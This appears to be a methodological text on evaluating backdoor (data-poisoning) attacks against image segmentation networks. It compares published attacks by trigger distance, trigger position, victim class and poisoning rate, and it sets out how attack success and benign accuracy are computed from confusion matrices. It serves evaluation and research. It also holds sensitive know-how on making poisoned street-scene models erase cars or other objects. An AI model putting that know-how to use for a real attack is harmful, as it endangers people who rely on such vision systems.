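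If each cell of the feature map represents an 8-by-8 block of the image and the rate is 12, the outer samples are 96 pixels above, below and to each side of the central one. Information from farther away has to arrive through a larger rate or through the overlapping views of earlier layers, so a distant trigger would plausibly have a weaker effect.

But the effect also depends on training. If every training trigger was beside a car, the network may have learned to react only to triggers there. Its ASR would then fall as the trigger moved away from the car, even if the architecture could use a much more distant trigger. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator needs models that have the same architecture but were trained with triggers in different positions.

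### The distance experiment

Lan and colleagues ran such an experiment with DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes. They placed the test triggers in four distance bands, measured from the trigger's centre to the nearest car pixel, and repeated each test three times. The table gives the ASR at a 5% poisoning rate. The ASR for the basic attack, NNI and PRL had standard deviations of 1.2 to 3.1 points across repeats.

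| Distance from trigger to car | Basic attack | NNI | PRL | NNI and PRL together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–60 pixels | 62.13% | 82.45% | 92.46% | 94.18% |
| 60–90 pixels | 62.14% | 57.41% | 91.34% | 60.18% |
| 90–120 pixels | 61.14% | 50.14% | 91.10% | 53.03% |
| 120–150 pixels | 54.74% | 45.62% | 90.75% | 46.28% |

Within 60 pixels, NNI beats the basic attack by 20 points. It falls five points behind in the next band and nine points behind at 120 to 150 pixels. Two evaluators who both followed the fixed-position rule would rank the two methods in opposite order if one tested only nearby triggers and the other tested only distant ones.

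The combination of NNI and PRL changes rank even more. It has the highest ASR of the four within 60 pixels, but a lower ASR than the basic attack beyond that. Lan and colleagues conjecture that the network first learns to link the victim pixels to a nearby trigger, and then doesn't use information from farther away.

Under the basic attack, DeepLabV3's ASR is only one point lower with the trigger 90 to 120 pixels away than at close range, so the architecture can use a distant trigger. NNI loses 32 points over the same distance with the same architecture. Most of that loss must then come from where NNI put its training triggers. Lan and colleagues say that models in general become harder to mislead as the trigger gets farther from the victim, but in their figures the effect is strong only for models trained with nearby triggers.

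The distance at which NNI loses its lead depends on the poisoning rate. At 1%, NNI is still 11 points ahead of the basic attack at 60 to 90 pixels, but it drops to 9.44% at 120 to 150 pixels, where the basic attack reaches 24.02%. At 15%, NNI leads by 12 points within 60 pixels, and beyond that the two methods stay within about three points of each other. In the farthest band the gap is 1.4 points with a standard error of about 1.3, so three repeats are not enough to show which is better.

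That calculation assumes that the repeats were separate training runs, but Lan and colleagues don't say whether they were. A fixed model normally gives the same score on the same files, so something must have changed between repeats. If they retrained the models, the standard deviations include random variation between training runs, which a comparison of methods needs to account for. If they only moved the triggers, two training runs of the same method could differ by much more than a reader would expect from the table.

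Some indirect evidence suggests that Lan and colleagues used a different model for each band. For the basic attack, the mIoU on untouched images varies between 73.05% and 73.26% across the four bands. Those images contain no trigger, so a single model would have the same score for every band. If they did use a single model, the table contains errors.

The headline results probably come from the nearest band, 0 to 60 pixels, because the ASRs of all three methods in the main table match that band's exactly at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 15%. NNI's training triggers were also placed in this range, so the shared test position was the most favourable one for NNI. Lan and colleagues write that NNI improves on the basic attack in all settings, which is true in the main table but not in their distance experiment. Their claim for PRL is much better supported, because PRL beats both other methods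 in every band at all three rates.

They also report distance results for other networks and for VOC, but many of those rows are almost exact multiples of the DeepLabV3 rows for Cityscapes, so they add little independent evidence.

### Testing over a range of distances

Using the same trigger position for every method makes the comparison controlled, but the resulting ranking holds only for that position. A published curve of ASR against distance is better. The evaluator makes one triggered copy of the test set for each distance band and runs every model on every copy. Only images with a permitted trigger position in every band should count, so that each point on the curve is computed from the same scenes.

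The bands should go beyond 150 pixels, which is less than 15% of the width of a Cityscapes image at the size Lan and colleagues used. A sheet on one pavement can easily be several hundred pixels from a car on the other side of the road. The image size should also be stated, because 60 pixels in their half-size images are 120 in the original photographs.

A band describes only the distance to the nearest car. If one car is 40 pixels from the trigger and another is 600 pixels away, the scene belongs to the 0–60 band, yet the pixels of both cars count towards its ASR. An evaluator can avoid this mixture by grouping victim pixels by their own distance from the trigger:

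ASR(d) = victim pixels at distance d labelled as the target class / all victim pixels at distance d

This curve needs only one triggered copy, but its shape is harder to interpret because nearby and distant cars may differ in size, and small cars may be easier or harder to erase at any distance. Comparing two models at the same d is still fair because both are tested on the same pixels.

Someone who wants a single number has to decide how often the trigger will be close to a car. Suppose this happens in a share p of cases and the trigger is 120 to 150 pixels away in the rest. At the 5% poisoning rate, NNI has the higher average ASR than the basic attack if

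82.45p + 45.62(1 − p) > 62.13p + 54.74(1 − p)

which holds when p is above 0.31. A poster beside a row of parked cars probably meets that condition, and one across a wide road may not. PRL has a higher average than either method whatever the value of p.

### When the training position moves too

Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of trigger position, using street photographs from BDD100K and the ConvNeXt-T network. They put the trigger at the centre of the victim car, at a random place on the car, or at a random place outside it.

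| Attack | Centre of the car | Elsewhere on the car | Outside the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car labelled as road | 94.28% | 88.85% | 70.14% |
| Car labelled as person | 93.52% | 92.82% | 90.20% |

Making the model label cars as road is clearly harder when the trigger is outside the car, but trigger position hardly matters when making it label cars as people. A position test on one pair of classes is therefore weak evidence about another pair, even when the network and victim class are the same.

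The top row probably measures something different from Lan and colleagues' distance curve, rather than extending it. Zhang and colleagues don't state whether they moved only the test triggers or the training triggers as well. In the attack that turns cars into road, the mIoU on untouched images was 63.10%, 61.20% and 63.45% for the three positions. A single model would have only one score on the same untouched images, so they presumably trained a new model for each position and moved the trigger in both training and testing.

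If so, the 70.14% measures how well a network learns a backdoor from triggers outside the car. It doesn't measure what happens when an attacker trains with triggers at the centre of cars and then has to put one on a wall. Judging by NNI, the ASR could be much lower in that case. To cover both questions, an evaluator can make a table with training positions as rows and test positions as columns. Cells where the two match show how well the network learns each position, and the other cells show how well that learning carries over to a new one.

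"Outside the car" is also imprecise. The trigger could be 10 pixels from the car or on the far side of the photograph, and Zhang and colleagues don't give the distances. Their 70.14% is an average over an unknown mixture of positions, so nobody can match it to one of Lan and colleagues' bands.

### Triggers that cannot share a position

Every trigger so far has been a patch that could, in principle, go in the same place for each method, but some designs don't allow this. Li and colleagues' black line runs along the top edge of every image, so it can't be placed 60 pixels from a car near the bottom. Lan and colleagues call a fair comparison with their own attack infeasible because the triggers and goals differ and because, in their view, Li and colleagues' paper leaves out details such as the trigger size and poisoning rate.

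They nevertheless recreated the line on Cityscapes at a 5% poisoning rate. It reached an ASR of 35.36%, compared with 62.13% for the Hello Kitty picture. With PRL, the line reached 56.23% and the picture 92.46%. They give no result for the line with NNI, presumably because a fixed line cannot move closer to the car.

The Hello Kitty scores are for triggers within 60 pixels of a car, and the line is probably much farther away in most scenes. For the basic attack, the 120–150 pixel band would be a somewhat fairer comparison. Hello Kitty's ASR in that band is 54.74%, which cuts its lead over the line from 27 points to 19. Under PRL its ASR there is still 90.75%, so its lead hardly changes. Distance up to 150 pixels therefore explains at most part of the line's disadvantage. The rest may come from the line's pattern, its fixed position or its even greater distance from the cars.

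The usual definition of trigger–victim distance, which measures from the trigger's centre, doesn't suit a line either. Suppose an image is 1,024 pixels wide and has a line eight pixels thick along the top. A car pixel 150 rows down and 1,000 columns across is about 510 pixels from the line's centre, but only 143 pixels from the part of the line directly above it. For long triggers, the distance to the nearest trigger pixel is more informative. The evaluator should then use that distance for the patches too, which reduces their distances by roughly half their width.

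The Object-Free Backdoor Attack (OFBA) of Mao and colleagues has a more basic conflict with IBA because the two attacks have no permitted trigger position in common. Lan and colleagues describe OFBA as requiring the trigger to be on the victim, whose class the attacker can choose at test time. IBA forbids putting the trigger there. According to Abbasi and colleagues, a model attacked with OFBA mislabels whichever object carries the trigger, so moving the patch from the car to the wall would remove the input that OFBA needs.

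Lan and colleagues put each attack's trigger in a different kind of position. They reported an ASR of 60.08% for OFBA and 62.13% for their basic attack, though their table may mix two poisoning rates. Zhang and colleagues also rebuilt the older attacks and kept the training settings consistent, but they didn't state where they put the triggers. They reported ASRs of 18.15% for the black line, 78.59% for OFBA, 83.14% for IBA and 94.28% for their own attack that turns cars into road.

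That 94.28% comes from a trigger at the centre of the car, where IBA isn't allowed to put one. With the trigger outside the car, Zhang and colleagues' attack reached only 70.14% on the same dataset and network. Its 11-point lead over IBA therefore becomes a 13-point deficit when both triggers must be off the car. This doesn't prove that IBA is the stronger method, because the distances, trigger sizes and opacity may still differ. But much of the original lead could come from placing the trigger on the car.

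### Matched positions or intended ones

One can reasonably object to matching positions at all, since an attacker who uses NNI intends to put the trigger near the victim. A test at 150 pixels therefore measures a use the method was never designed for. By the same reasoning, OFBA's patch should be on the car, and Li and colleagues' line should stay at the top of the image. Testing each method in its intended position shows how well it works when the attacker gets the conditions the method needs.

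The trigger positions that different methods intend are not equally easy for an attacker to use. An attacker can leave a printed sheet on a pavement, but needs access to a particular car to put a sticker on it, and must tamper with the camera or its images to draw a line across the top of every frame. If a paper compares methods only at their intended positions, a method can score best because it assumes a more powerful attacker. Testing the methods at the same position removes this advantage, at least for those that can use that position.

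For patches such as those of the basic attack, NNI and PRL, the matched curve should be the main result. Each method's intended position can be marked on the curve; for NNI, this is the band nearest the car. Readers can then see how well the method does at its intended position and how quickly its ASR falls when the trigger is placed elsewhere.

If the attacks have no trigger position in common, the evaluator has to use each attack's intended position and should present the result as a comparison of whole attacks, because a difference in ASR then reflects the trigger's position, size and pattern as well as the training method. The evaluator should report whether each trigger hides victim pixels and what access the attacker would need, and should also run the clean control on each triggered copy of the test set.

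A partial match is sometimes possible. If one method needs the trigger on the car and another allows it anywhere, an evaluator can test both on the car and then test only the flexible method elsewhere. IBA doesn't allow the trigger to cover the victim, but this restriction has little effect on its ASR. The evaluator could therefore relax it for one extra test to compare IBA directly with OFBA, as long as they disclose that the result departs from IBA's rules.

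### What else has to match

Trigger position is one of the conditions that can change an ASR. Zhang and colleagues varied several of them separately, using ConvNeXt-T on BDD100K and their attack that makes the model label cars as road. Their results suggest which differences matter most.

| What changed | Lowest ASR | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Victim class, eight kinds of object | 1.43% | 94.28% |
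| Position, on or outside the car | 70.14% | 94.28% |
| Poisoning rate, 5% to 50% | 87.94% | 94.28% |
| Trigger intensity, 0.2 to 0.8 | 89.37% | 94.64% |
| Target class, 11 kinds of background | 90.58% | 94.28% |
| Number of triggers, one to five | 91.45% | 94.28% |
| Size, 1/12 to 1/4 of the car's width | 92.30% | 95.16% |
| Shape, four designs | 91.90% | 94.64% |

The victim class has by far the largest effect, followed by position. Some of the smaller differences may be chance. The ASR falls from 94.28% to 92.74% when the trigger's intensity rises from 0.4 to 0.6, then climbs to 94.64% at 0.8. A stronger trigger shouldn't make the attack weaker and then stronger, so differences of about two points are hard to trust without repeated training runs.

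In the victim-class experiment, the target was always road. The ASR was 94.28% for cars, 79.68% for bicycles and 74.98% for people, but only 40.54% for riders and 1.43% for trains. Zhang and colleagues attribute the result for trains to their rarity in the dataset. They also find that the ASR tends to rise as the victim becomes more similar to the target in the network's internal features. These two explanations are hard to separate because riders and trains are also among the classes they list as least similar to the others. The target-class experiment makes similarity look less important, at least for a common victim, since the ASR for turning cars into sky was 92.50%.

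Comparing one method on cars with another on riders would mostly measure the difference between the classes, whatever its cause. Lan and colleagues found the same ordering over a smaller range. At a 15% poisoning rate, their basic attack turned 82.33% of car pixels into road but only 64.01% of rider pixels. A rare class may also limit how many training images an attacker can alter, so an evaluator should match both the nominal poisoning rate and the number of altered images that contain the victim class.

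The other ranges in the table shouldn't be taken as general limits. Varying the poisoning rate between 5% and 50% makes little difference to Zhang and colleagues' attack, but the ASR of Lan and colleagues' basic attack rises from 27.65% at a rate of 1% to 93.04% at 20%. Extra triggers don't help when the victim class is cars, but they help a lot when it is a large surface. When Zhang and colleagues tried to make the model label pavement as road, the ASR was 48.64% with one trigger and 93.15% with five. If an image contains several triggers, all of their positions have to match across methods.

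The network must also be the same across methods. At a 5% poisoning rate on Cityscapes, the basic attack's ASR was 62.13% on DeepLabV3 and 82.21% on SegFormer, a transformer-based network. The trigger picture mattered much less in Lan and colleagues' tests. Replacing Hello Kitty with an apple or a conference logo changed the basic attack's ASR by at most about three points, and PRL outperformed NNI with all three pictures.

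## Computing the scores

Two papers can test the same network with the same trigger positions and still report different scores, because they count different pixels or compare the predictions with different labels. An evaluator can compute all the usual scores from one confusion matrix per test, which is a table of pixel counts. Each row is a true class, each column is a predicted class, and each cell gives the number of pixels with that combination.

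Take a toy image with 50 road, 20 car and 30 building pixels, and an attack that aims to turn cars into road. With the trigger in view, a backdoored model labels the pixels as follows:

| True class | Labelled road | Labelled car | Labelled building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road (50 pixels) | 48 | 0 | 2 |
| Car (20 pixels) | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Building (30 pixels) | 1 | 0 | 29 |

### The three standard scores

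P_ij is the number of pixels of true class i that the model labels as class j in the poisoned test, and B_ij is the same count in the benign test. The victim class is v and the target class is t.

The attack success rate comes from the poisoned test and uses only the victim pixels, which the evaluator finds with the true labels:

ASR = P_vt / Σ_j P_vj

In the example, the model labels 18 of the 20 car pixels as road, so the ASR is 90%. A car pixel that receives a third label counts as a failure of the attack. If the model labelled 13 car pixels as road, 5 as building and 2 as car, the ASR would be 65%, although 90% of the car pixels would be mislabelled. An evaluator who worries about missed cars should therefore also report the share of victim pixels that lose their true label.

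Poisoned benign accuracy (PBA) also comes from the poisoned test, but it uses only the non-victim pixels and compares them with the true labels. The evaluator deletes the victim row from the matrix and computes the IoU of every other class k:

IoU_k = P_kk / (Σ_j P_kj + Σ_(i≠v) P_ik − P_kk)

The denominator is the number of pixels that truly belong to k plus the number of non-victim pixels labelled k, minus the overlap so that no pixel is counted twice. The IoU is 48/51 for road and 29/32 for building. PBA is the mean of these IoUs, 92.4%.

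Clean benign accuracy (CBA) comes from the benign test and uses all labelled pixels and the true labels. It is the ordinary mIoU, so no row is deleted:

CBA = mean over all k of B_kk / (Σ_j B_kj + Σ_i B_ik − B_kk)

Computing CBA requires the model's output for the untouched image. Suppose the model labels 49 road, 19 car and 29 building pixels in that image correctly. It mislabels one road pixel as building, and one car pixel and one building pixel as road. The IoUs are then 49/52, 19/20 and 29/31, and CBA is 94.3%.

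### Why PBA ignores the victim pixels

An ordinary mIoU on the triggered image, computed over all pixels with the true labels, is 56.7% instead of 92.4%. The IoU for building stays at 29/32, while car drops to 2/20, as expected from an attack on cars. Road also drops, from 48/51 (94.1%) to 48/69 (69.6%), although the model labels the same 48 road pixels correctly in both calculations. The 18 car pixels that the model labels as road count as false positives for road and enlarge its denominator. A successful attack therefore lowers the IoU of both the class that disappears and the class that replaces it.

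PBA is meant to measure whether the trigger disturbs the rest of the scene, so it should exclude both of these losses. Leaving car out of the average removes only one of them. If the evaluator averages road and building but keeps the car pixels in the matrix, the score is 80.1%, twelve points too low. Lan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring the predictions for victim pixels, and Zhang and colleagues by masking those pixels out. In practice, the evaluator does this before counting anything, by giving victim pixels the "ignore" value that segmentation programs reserve for unlabelled areas.

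The evaluation code must still explicitly exclude the victim class from the average. After the masking, no true car pixels remain, but the model may label a stray road or building pixel as car. Suppose it does this to one of the 48 road pixels it previously labelled correctly. Car then has one false positive and an IoU of zero. The mean IoU is 91.4% over road and building, but 60.9% over all three classes. Many programs drop a class only if it has neither true nor predicted pixels, so this one pixel would lower the mean they report by about 30 points. The effect is smaller with 19 classes but still matters. If 18 classes average 75%, adding a zero for car lowers the mean to 71.1%.

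### Comparing PBA with CBA

PBA averages over one fewer class than CBA, so the two can differ even if the trigger has no effect. The average falls if the omitted class is one the model recognises well and rises if it is a difficult one.

Lan and colleagues use this to explain why their PBA is slightly below their CBA. For the clean DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes, the CBA is 73.56% and the PBA is 71.43%. The explanation can account for only part of that gap. Even if the model's IoU for cars were 100%, the other 18 classes would average 72.09%. At least 0.6 points of the gap must come from something else, such as errors on the pixels that the trigger covers.

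The gap is reversed in one of the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, where trains are the victim class, with a CBA of 61.85% and a PBA of 65.30%. If the model never recognised trains, the other 18 classes would average 65.29%, so leaving out a class with an IoU of zero would explain the gap almost exactly. The PBA is also about 3.5 points above the CBA when people are the victim class, but leaving out that class could explain the gap only if the model hardly ever recognised people, which is much less likely for a class that appears so often in street photographs.

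An evaluator should measure the trigger's effect on non-victim pixels by comparing the masked mIoU in the two tests. In the toy image, it is 94.8% without the trigger and 92.4% with it, so the trigger lowers it by 2.4 points. Subtracting PBA from CBA would give 1.9 points, partly because CBA includes the cars.

### Scoring against the attacker's labels

Some papers score triggered images against the attacker's labels, which mark every car pixel as road. This adds the car row of the confusion matrix to the road row. There are now 70 road pixels, and the model labels 66 of them correctly, so road has an IoU of 66/71, or 93.0%. Building stays at 90.6%.

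The attacker's map has no car pixels, but the model still labels two pixels as car. The IoU for car is therefore 0/2, or zero. The mIoU is 61.2% if the evaluator includes car and 91.8% if the evaluator leaves it out.

The two leftover pixels can also change the score sharply. If the attack had converted them too, the car class would have no true or predicted pixels, and its IoU would be 0/0. A program that drops only undefined classes gives an mIoU of 61.7% when 19 of the 20 car pixels become road, and 93.2% when all 20 do. Dropping every class that is missing from the attacker's labels, whatever the model predicts, is safer.

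The next table compares the backdoored model with one that is unaffected by the trigger. The second model labels all 20 car pixels as car and labels the other 80 pixels the same way the backdoored model does.

| Score on the triggered image | 18 car pixels become road | All 20 stay car |
|---|---|---|
| ASR | 90% | 0% |
| PBA | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| mIoU, true labels | 56.7% | 94.9% |
| mIoU, attacker's labels, car counted as zero | 61.2% | 52.7% |
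| mIoU, attacker's labels, car dropped | 91.8% | 79.1% |
| Pixel accuracy, attacker's labels | 95% | 77% |
| Share of all pixels with a wrong label | 21% | 3% |

Only PBA is the same for both models, because only it excludes the pixels that the attack aims to change. A successful attack lowers the mIoU if the evaluator uses the true labels and raises it if the evaluator uses the attacker's labels. If a report doesn't define "attacked mIoU", readers cannot know whether a higher number means a stronger or weaker attack.

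### What Li and colleagues measure

Li and colleagues report five scores. On benign images they compute mean IoU (mIOU-B) and pixel accuracy (PA-B). On attacked images they compute the same two measures over all pixels (mIOU-A and PA-A), plus an ASR, which is the pixel accuracy on objects whose label the attack changes. For an attack on one class, this ASR equals the share of victim pixels that become the target class, so the toy image also scores 90% under their definition.

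They don't state which labels they use for mIOU-A, but in the fixed-road-scene attack they probably compare the output with the road scene that the attacker wanted. A clean DeepLabv3 had an mIOU-A of only 4.0% on images with the black line, compared with an mIOU-B of 35.3%. A thin line at the top of the image could hardly make a clean model that much worse at recognising the actual scene.

They must also have dropped classes that the road scene doesn't contain from the average. The backdoored model had an mIOU-A of 78.5%, and their dataset, ADE20K, has 150 classes. If absent classes had counted as zero, the model could have reached 78.5% only if that one photograph contained at least 118 of the 150 classes.

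Li and colleagues write that mIOU-A, PA-A and ASR are the same for the attack that labels everything as wall. This is because the attacker's map contains only wall, so no pixel can be a false positive for wall and the IoU is the share of pixels that the model labels as wall. But the three can be equal only if the ASR also counts pixels that really are wall, which the definition of ASR should exclude because their labels don't change. The clean model's ASR of 14.8% suggests that the ASR does count these pixels. If it excluded them, mislabelling other things as wall would make up about half of the clean model's errors. More likely, much of the 14.8% is real wall that the model labelled correctly.

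PA-A depends heavily on how much of the image the victim class fills. In the palm-tree attack, the clean DeepLabv3 had a PA-A of 67.5% and an ASR of 0%, while the backdoored one had a PA-A of 74.2% and an ASR of 77.9%. If the two models did equally well on everything else, people filled about 9% of the pixels in the attacked images (6.7/0.779). The same attack on a class that fills 1% of the pixels would raise PA-A by less than a point.

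### Counting every wrong pixel as a success

*Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi, 2022) defines ASR for segmentation as the percentage of misclassified pixels on triggered images. In the toy image, 18 car pixels, 2 road pixels and 1 building pixel have wrong labels, so the ASR by this definition is 21%. The usual definition gives 90% for the same output.

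The paper's definition fits its own attack, WABA, better than it fits the toy example. WABA faintly blends the coarse shapes and colours of another picture into an aerial or satellite image. In the altered training images, it raises every class number by one, so every pixel is a victim and none are left for computing a PBA. The attack is untargeted, so any wrong label achieves the attacker's goal.

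The drawback is that ordinary mistakes count as successful attacks. Dräger and colleagues tested two attacks that use visible patches on Vaihingen, a set of aerial photographs with six classes. The ASRs were 15.90% and 15.50% on the PSPNet network, and 16.31% and 16.63% on LinkNet. These four values are so close that they probably reflect errors the networks make anyway. The ASR of a clean network on the same triggered images would show whether they do, but that cell is empty in their table.

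Damage to a model also raises this kind of ASR. An attack called WaNet, which slightly warps the image, had an ASR of 58.18% on LinkNet. The same model scored 33.16% on benign images, compared with 82.24% for a clean model, so many of the pixels counted in its ASR would presumably have wrong labels even without the trigger. A stricter ASR would count only pixels whose label moves to the next class number, because the attacker trained the model to make that change.

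Those benign scores are not mIoU either. Dräger and colleagues use the F1 score, averaged over classes:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For a single class, IoU = F1 / (2 − F1), so an F1 of 82% corresponds to an IoU of 69%. The conversion isn't exact for an average over several classes, but mean F1 is never lower than mIoU on the same output. In the toy image, computing PBA with F1 instead of IoU would raise it from 92.4% to 96.0%.

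### The published conventions side by side

Brosch and Maag's score names, mIoU-A and mIoU-B, are similar to those of Li and colleagues, but Brosch and Maag exclude the victim pixels from mIoU-A. They equate the two scores with the PBA and CBA of Lan and colleagues and of *ConSeg*, the motorcycle-trigger paper by Abbasi and colleagues.

| Paper | Benign test | ASR in the poisoned test | Other scores in the poisoned test |
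|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | mIOU-B and PA-B, all pixels | Accuracy, by the attacker's labels, on pixels that should change | mIOU-A and PA-A, all pixels, apparently by the attacker's labels |
| Lan and colleagues | CBA | Share of victim pixels labelled as the target | PBA |
| Abbasi and colleagues (*ConSeg*) | CBA | Reported as ASR | PBA |
| Zhang and colleagues | CBA | Share of victim pixels labelled as the target, within a region or object for some attacks | PBA |
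| Brosch and Maag | mIoU-B (same as CBA) | Share of victim pixels labelled as the target, within a region for one attack | mIoU-A (same as PBA) |
| Dräger and colleagues | Mean F1 | Share of all pixels with a wrong label | Mean F1, all pixels |

In the toy image, the two versions of mIoU-A happen to be close, at 91.8% by the method Li and colleagues appear to use and 92.4% by Brosch and Maag's. If the model ignores the trigger, the first drops to 79.1% and the second stays at 92.4%.

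*ConSeg* shows why an evaluator shouldn't reuse training labels to compute ASR. According to Brosch and Maag, its default setting relabels the victim as the target but also gives 20 pixels inside the victim region the labels of five related classes. If ASR were computed against those labels, the model would have to reproduce these scattered pixels to reach 100%. The 20 pixels hardly matter for a 20,000-pixel car, but they make up a fifth of a distant 100-pixel car.

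### Attacks on part of a class

Some attacks aim to make the model predict a car where there is only road. Road is then the victim class, but the attacker doesn't want the model to label all of it as car. Zhang and colleagues therefore count only the victim pixels in the region where the false object should appear. Brosch and Maag do the same and exclude only that region from mIoU-A.

Suppose the attacker wants the model to label 10 of the 50 road pixels in the toy image as car, and the model labels 9 of them that way. The ASR is 90% over the 10 targeted pixels and 18% over all 50 road pixels. The first figure is the sensible one, because even a perfect attack would score only 20% over all the road pixels.

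Because the ASR covers only the region, another score is needed to measure any spillover. If the model also labels five road pixels outside the region as car, the ASR doesn't change, but Brosch and Maag's mIoU-A falls because those pixels are misses for road and false positives for car. If an evaluator excluded all the road pixels instead, none of the poisoned-test scores would reflect the error.

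The choice of pixels also affects comparisons between types of attack. Zhang and colleagues call the road-to-car attack their most effective, with an ASR of 98.35% on ConvNeXt-T, compared with 94.28% for the car-to-road attack. But the road-to-car ASR covers only the chosen patches of road, while the car-to-road ASR covers every car pixel, so the four-point difference is weak evidence that road is easier to attack than cars.

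For attacks on individual objects, Zhang and colleagues count only the targeted object's pixels. PBA should then exclude only that object and still include car in the class average.

### Masks without classes

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) needs different definitions because it doesn't assign classes. A user gives it a prompt, such as a point or a box, and it outputs a mask outlining the object there. Zhang and colleagues attacked a small version of SAM 2 on photographs of chemistry experiments. They report an ASR of 91.34% for distorting a mask, 90.82% for erasing one and 91.66% for adding a false one.

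They don't define what counts as a success for a mask, and the usual formula doesn't apply because it requires a target class. The ASR depends heavily on that definition. Suppose each object has 1,000 pixels, and the trigger removes 900 of them from the mask in every test image. The ASR is 90% if the evaluator counts missing pixels, 0% if only an empty mask counts as a success, and 100% if a success is an IoU below 0.5 between the mask and the object.

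Distortion needs a threshold even more, since almost any change to an image moves the edge of a mask slightly. Running a clean SAM on the same triggered images with the same prompts would show how much the edge moves without a backdoor. The ASRs for SAM are also reported without a PBA or CBA. A suitable benign score would be the average IoU between predicted and true masks on untouched images, with the same prompts.

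### Pooling pixels or averaging images

An evaluator can pool the pixels from all images and compute one ASR, or compute an ASR for each image and average the results. Suppose the test set has two images, one with 10,000 victim pixels and the other with 100. If the model labels 99% of the victim pixels in the first image as the target class and none in the second, the pooled ASR is 9,900/10,100, or 98.0%, while the average over images is 49.5%.

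Pooling gives every pixel equal weight, so large nearby cars dominate the score. A car of 200 by 100 pixels counts as much as a hundred distant cars of 20 by 10. The pooled ASR is a good measure of how much car area disappears, but it can hide a complete failure of the attack on small cars. Averaging over images makes that failure visible, but it gives an image with a few car pixels at the edge as much influence as one of a full car park.

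Lan and colleagues compute ASR by dividing the number of successful pixels by the number of victim pixels, and Zhang and colleagues give the same formula. Both counts presumably cover the whole test set, though neither group says so. Pooling the counts across images is the better default because it matches the usual way of computing mIoU, which adds up the confusion matrices of all images before calculating IoU.

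Images with no victim pixels should be left out of the average, because their ASR is 0/0. If 30% of the images contain victim pixels and the ASR is 90% in each, counting the others as zero lowers the average from 90% to 27%.

Some test programs compute a score for each batch of images and average those scores, so the result depends on the batch size. For the two images above, such a program reports 98.0% if they share a batch and 49.5% if they don't. Adding up the raw counts and dividing once at the end avoids the problem.

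The same choice affects PBA and CBA. Suppose one image has 1,000 traffic-sign pixels, and the model labels 900 of them as sign and no other pixels as sign. A second image has no signs, but the model labels 50 of its pixels as sign. The pooled IoU for signs is 900/1,050, or 85.7%. The average IoU over images is 45% if the second image counts as zero and 90% if the program skips it.

Pooling produces very large pixel counts, which can make a score look more certain than it is. The Vaihingen test set of Dräger and colleagues has nearly 24 million pixels, but they come from five images. Neighbouring pixels tend to succeed or fail together, so the number of images is a better guide to the uncertainty than the number of pixels. An evaluator can estimate this uncertainty by repeatedly drawing test images at random, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the pooled score each time.

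### What a paper has to state

For other people to compare its scores, a paper has to state:

- which pixels count as victim pixels, and whether a region or a particular object limits them
- whether a success requires the target class or any wrong label
- whether each mIoU uses the true labels or the attacker's
- whether PBA ignores the victim pixels and the pixels under the trigger
- which classes each average covers, and what happens to a class with no true pixels
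- whether the scores pool pixels or average over images, and how images without a victim enter
- the image size at which the program compares predictions with labels.

It helps to publish the confusion matrices of both tests, for the backdoored model and the clean one, because readers can then compute almost every score in this section themselves. The matrices don't show differences between images, so a file listing the numbers of victim pixels and successes in each image should accompany them.

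## What each test shows about effectiveness and stealth

An evaluator who runs a clean model and a backdoored model through both tests gets four confusion matrices. Showing that an attack works requires comparing two of them, as does showing that it stays hidden.

| Claim | Score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The attack is effective | Share of victim pixels labelled as the target | Backdoored and clean models, both in the poisoned test |
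| The trigger causes the change | Share of victim pixels labelled as the target | Backdoored model in the poisoned test and in the benign test |
| The model looks normal without the trigger | mIoU | Backdoored and clean models, both in the benign test |
| The trigger leaves other pixels alone | mIoU on non-victim pixels | Backdoored and clean models, both in the poisoned test |

Suppose an attack is meant to turn pavement into road, and the two models label these shares of pavement pixels as road:

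| Model | Benign test | Poisoned test |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8% | 10% |
| Backdoored | 15% | 93% |

The attack success rate (ASR) is 93%, but 8 of those points are ordinary confusion between pavement and road, which the clean model shows on untouched images. Adding the trigger raises the clean model's rate by 2 points, and training on altered data raises the rate on untouched images by 7. The remaining 76 points appear only when the backdoored model is tested on triggered images.

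### Effectiveness compared with a clean model

The basic measure of effectiveness is the difference between the ASR and the clean model's score on the same triggered copy, 83 points in this example. Li and colleagues published this control for three networks. The table gives the ASRs for two of their attacks, both triggered by the black line.

| Network | Everything to wall: clean | Everything to wall: backdoored | Person to palm: clean | Person to palm: backdoored |
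|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3 | 14.8% | 99.8% | 0% | 77.9% |
| DenseASPP | 16.8% | 99.6% | 0% | 83.2% |
| DANet | 15.3% | 99.2% | 0% | 81.9% |

The clean scores in the wall attack come partly from real walls. In the palm attack, the clean scores are zero, so the whole attack success rate (ASR) counts as an effect of the attack.

On DeepLabv3, the wall attack leads the palm attack by 22 points in raw ASR, but by only 7 points after subtraction (85.0 against 77.9). The subtraction is a little unfair to the wall attack, which cannot gain anything on pixels that the clean model already labels as wall. An alternative is to ask what share of the remaining pixels the attack changed. With A for the ASR and C for the clean model's score,

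share of available pixels changed = (A − C) / (1 − C)

This gives 99.8% for the wall attack and 77.9% for the palm attack. The formula assumes that pixels already labelled as wall keep that label. Readers can make either calculation if a report includes both A and C.

The control matters more when an attack is weaker. The attack on DenseASPP that used a real wall in the picture as its trigger had an ASR of 50.9%. Subtracting the clean model's 16.8% leaves about 34 points. Even that may overstate the attack's effect, because Li and colleagues report only one clean score, and it probably wasn't measured on photographs chosen for containing walls.

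Zhang and colleagues don't report an ASR for a clean model. For turning cars into road, the correction is probably tiny, since a clean DeepLabV3 labelled only 0.13% of car pixels as road in the Cityscapes test by Lan and colleagues. It could be larger for turning pavement into road. BadSeg chooses victim and target classes that are close in a network's internal features, and a clean model is more likely to confuse such classes.

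### The backdoored model without the trigger

A second control is the share of victim pixels that the backdoored model labels as the target class in the benign test. If this share is high, the model makes the mistake the attacker wants even without the trigger. That weakens the evidence that the trigger causes the mistake, and users may also notice the fault.

CBA is a poor substitute for this control. Suppose a model's only error on untouched images is to label 5% of car pixels as road. The IoU for cars falls to 95%, which lowers the mean over 19 classes by only 0.26 points. The IoU for road falls even less if road covers much more of the image than cars do. Normal variation between training runs would hide a difference of that size, but counting the car pixels labelled as road would show it clearly.

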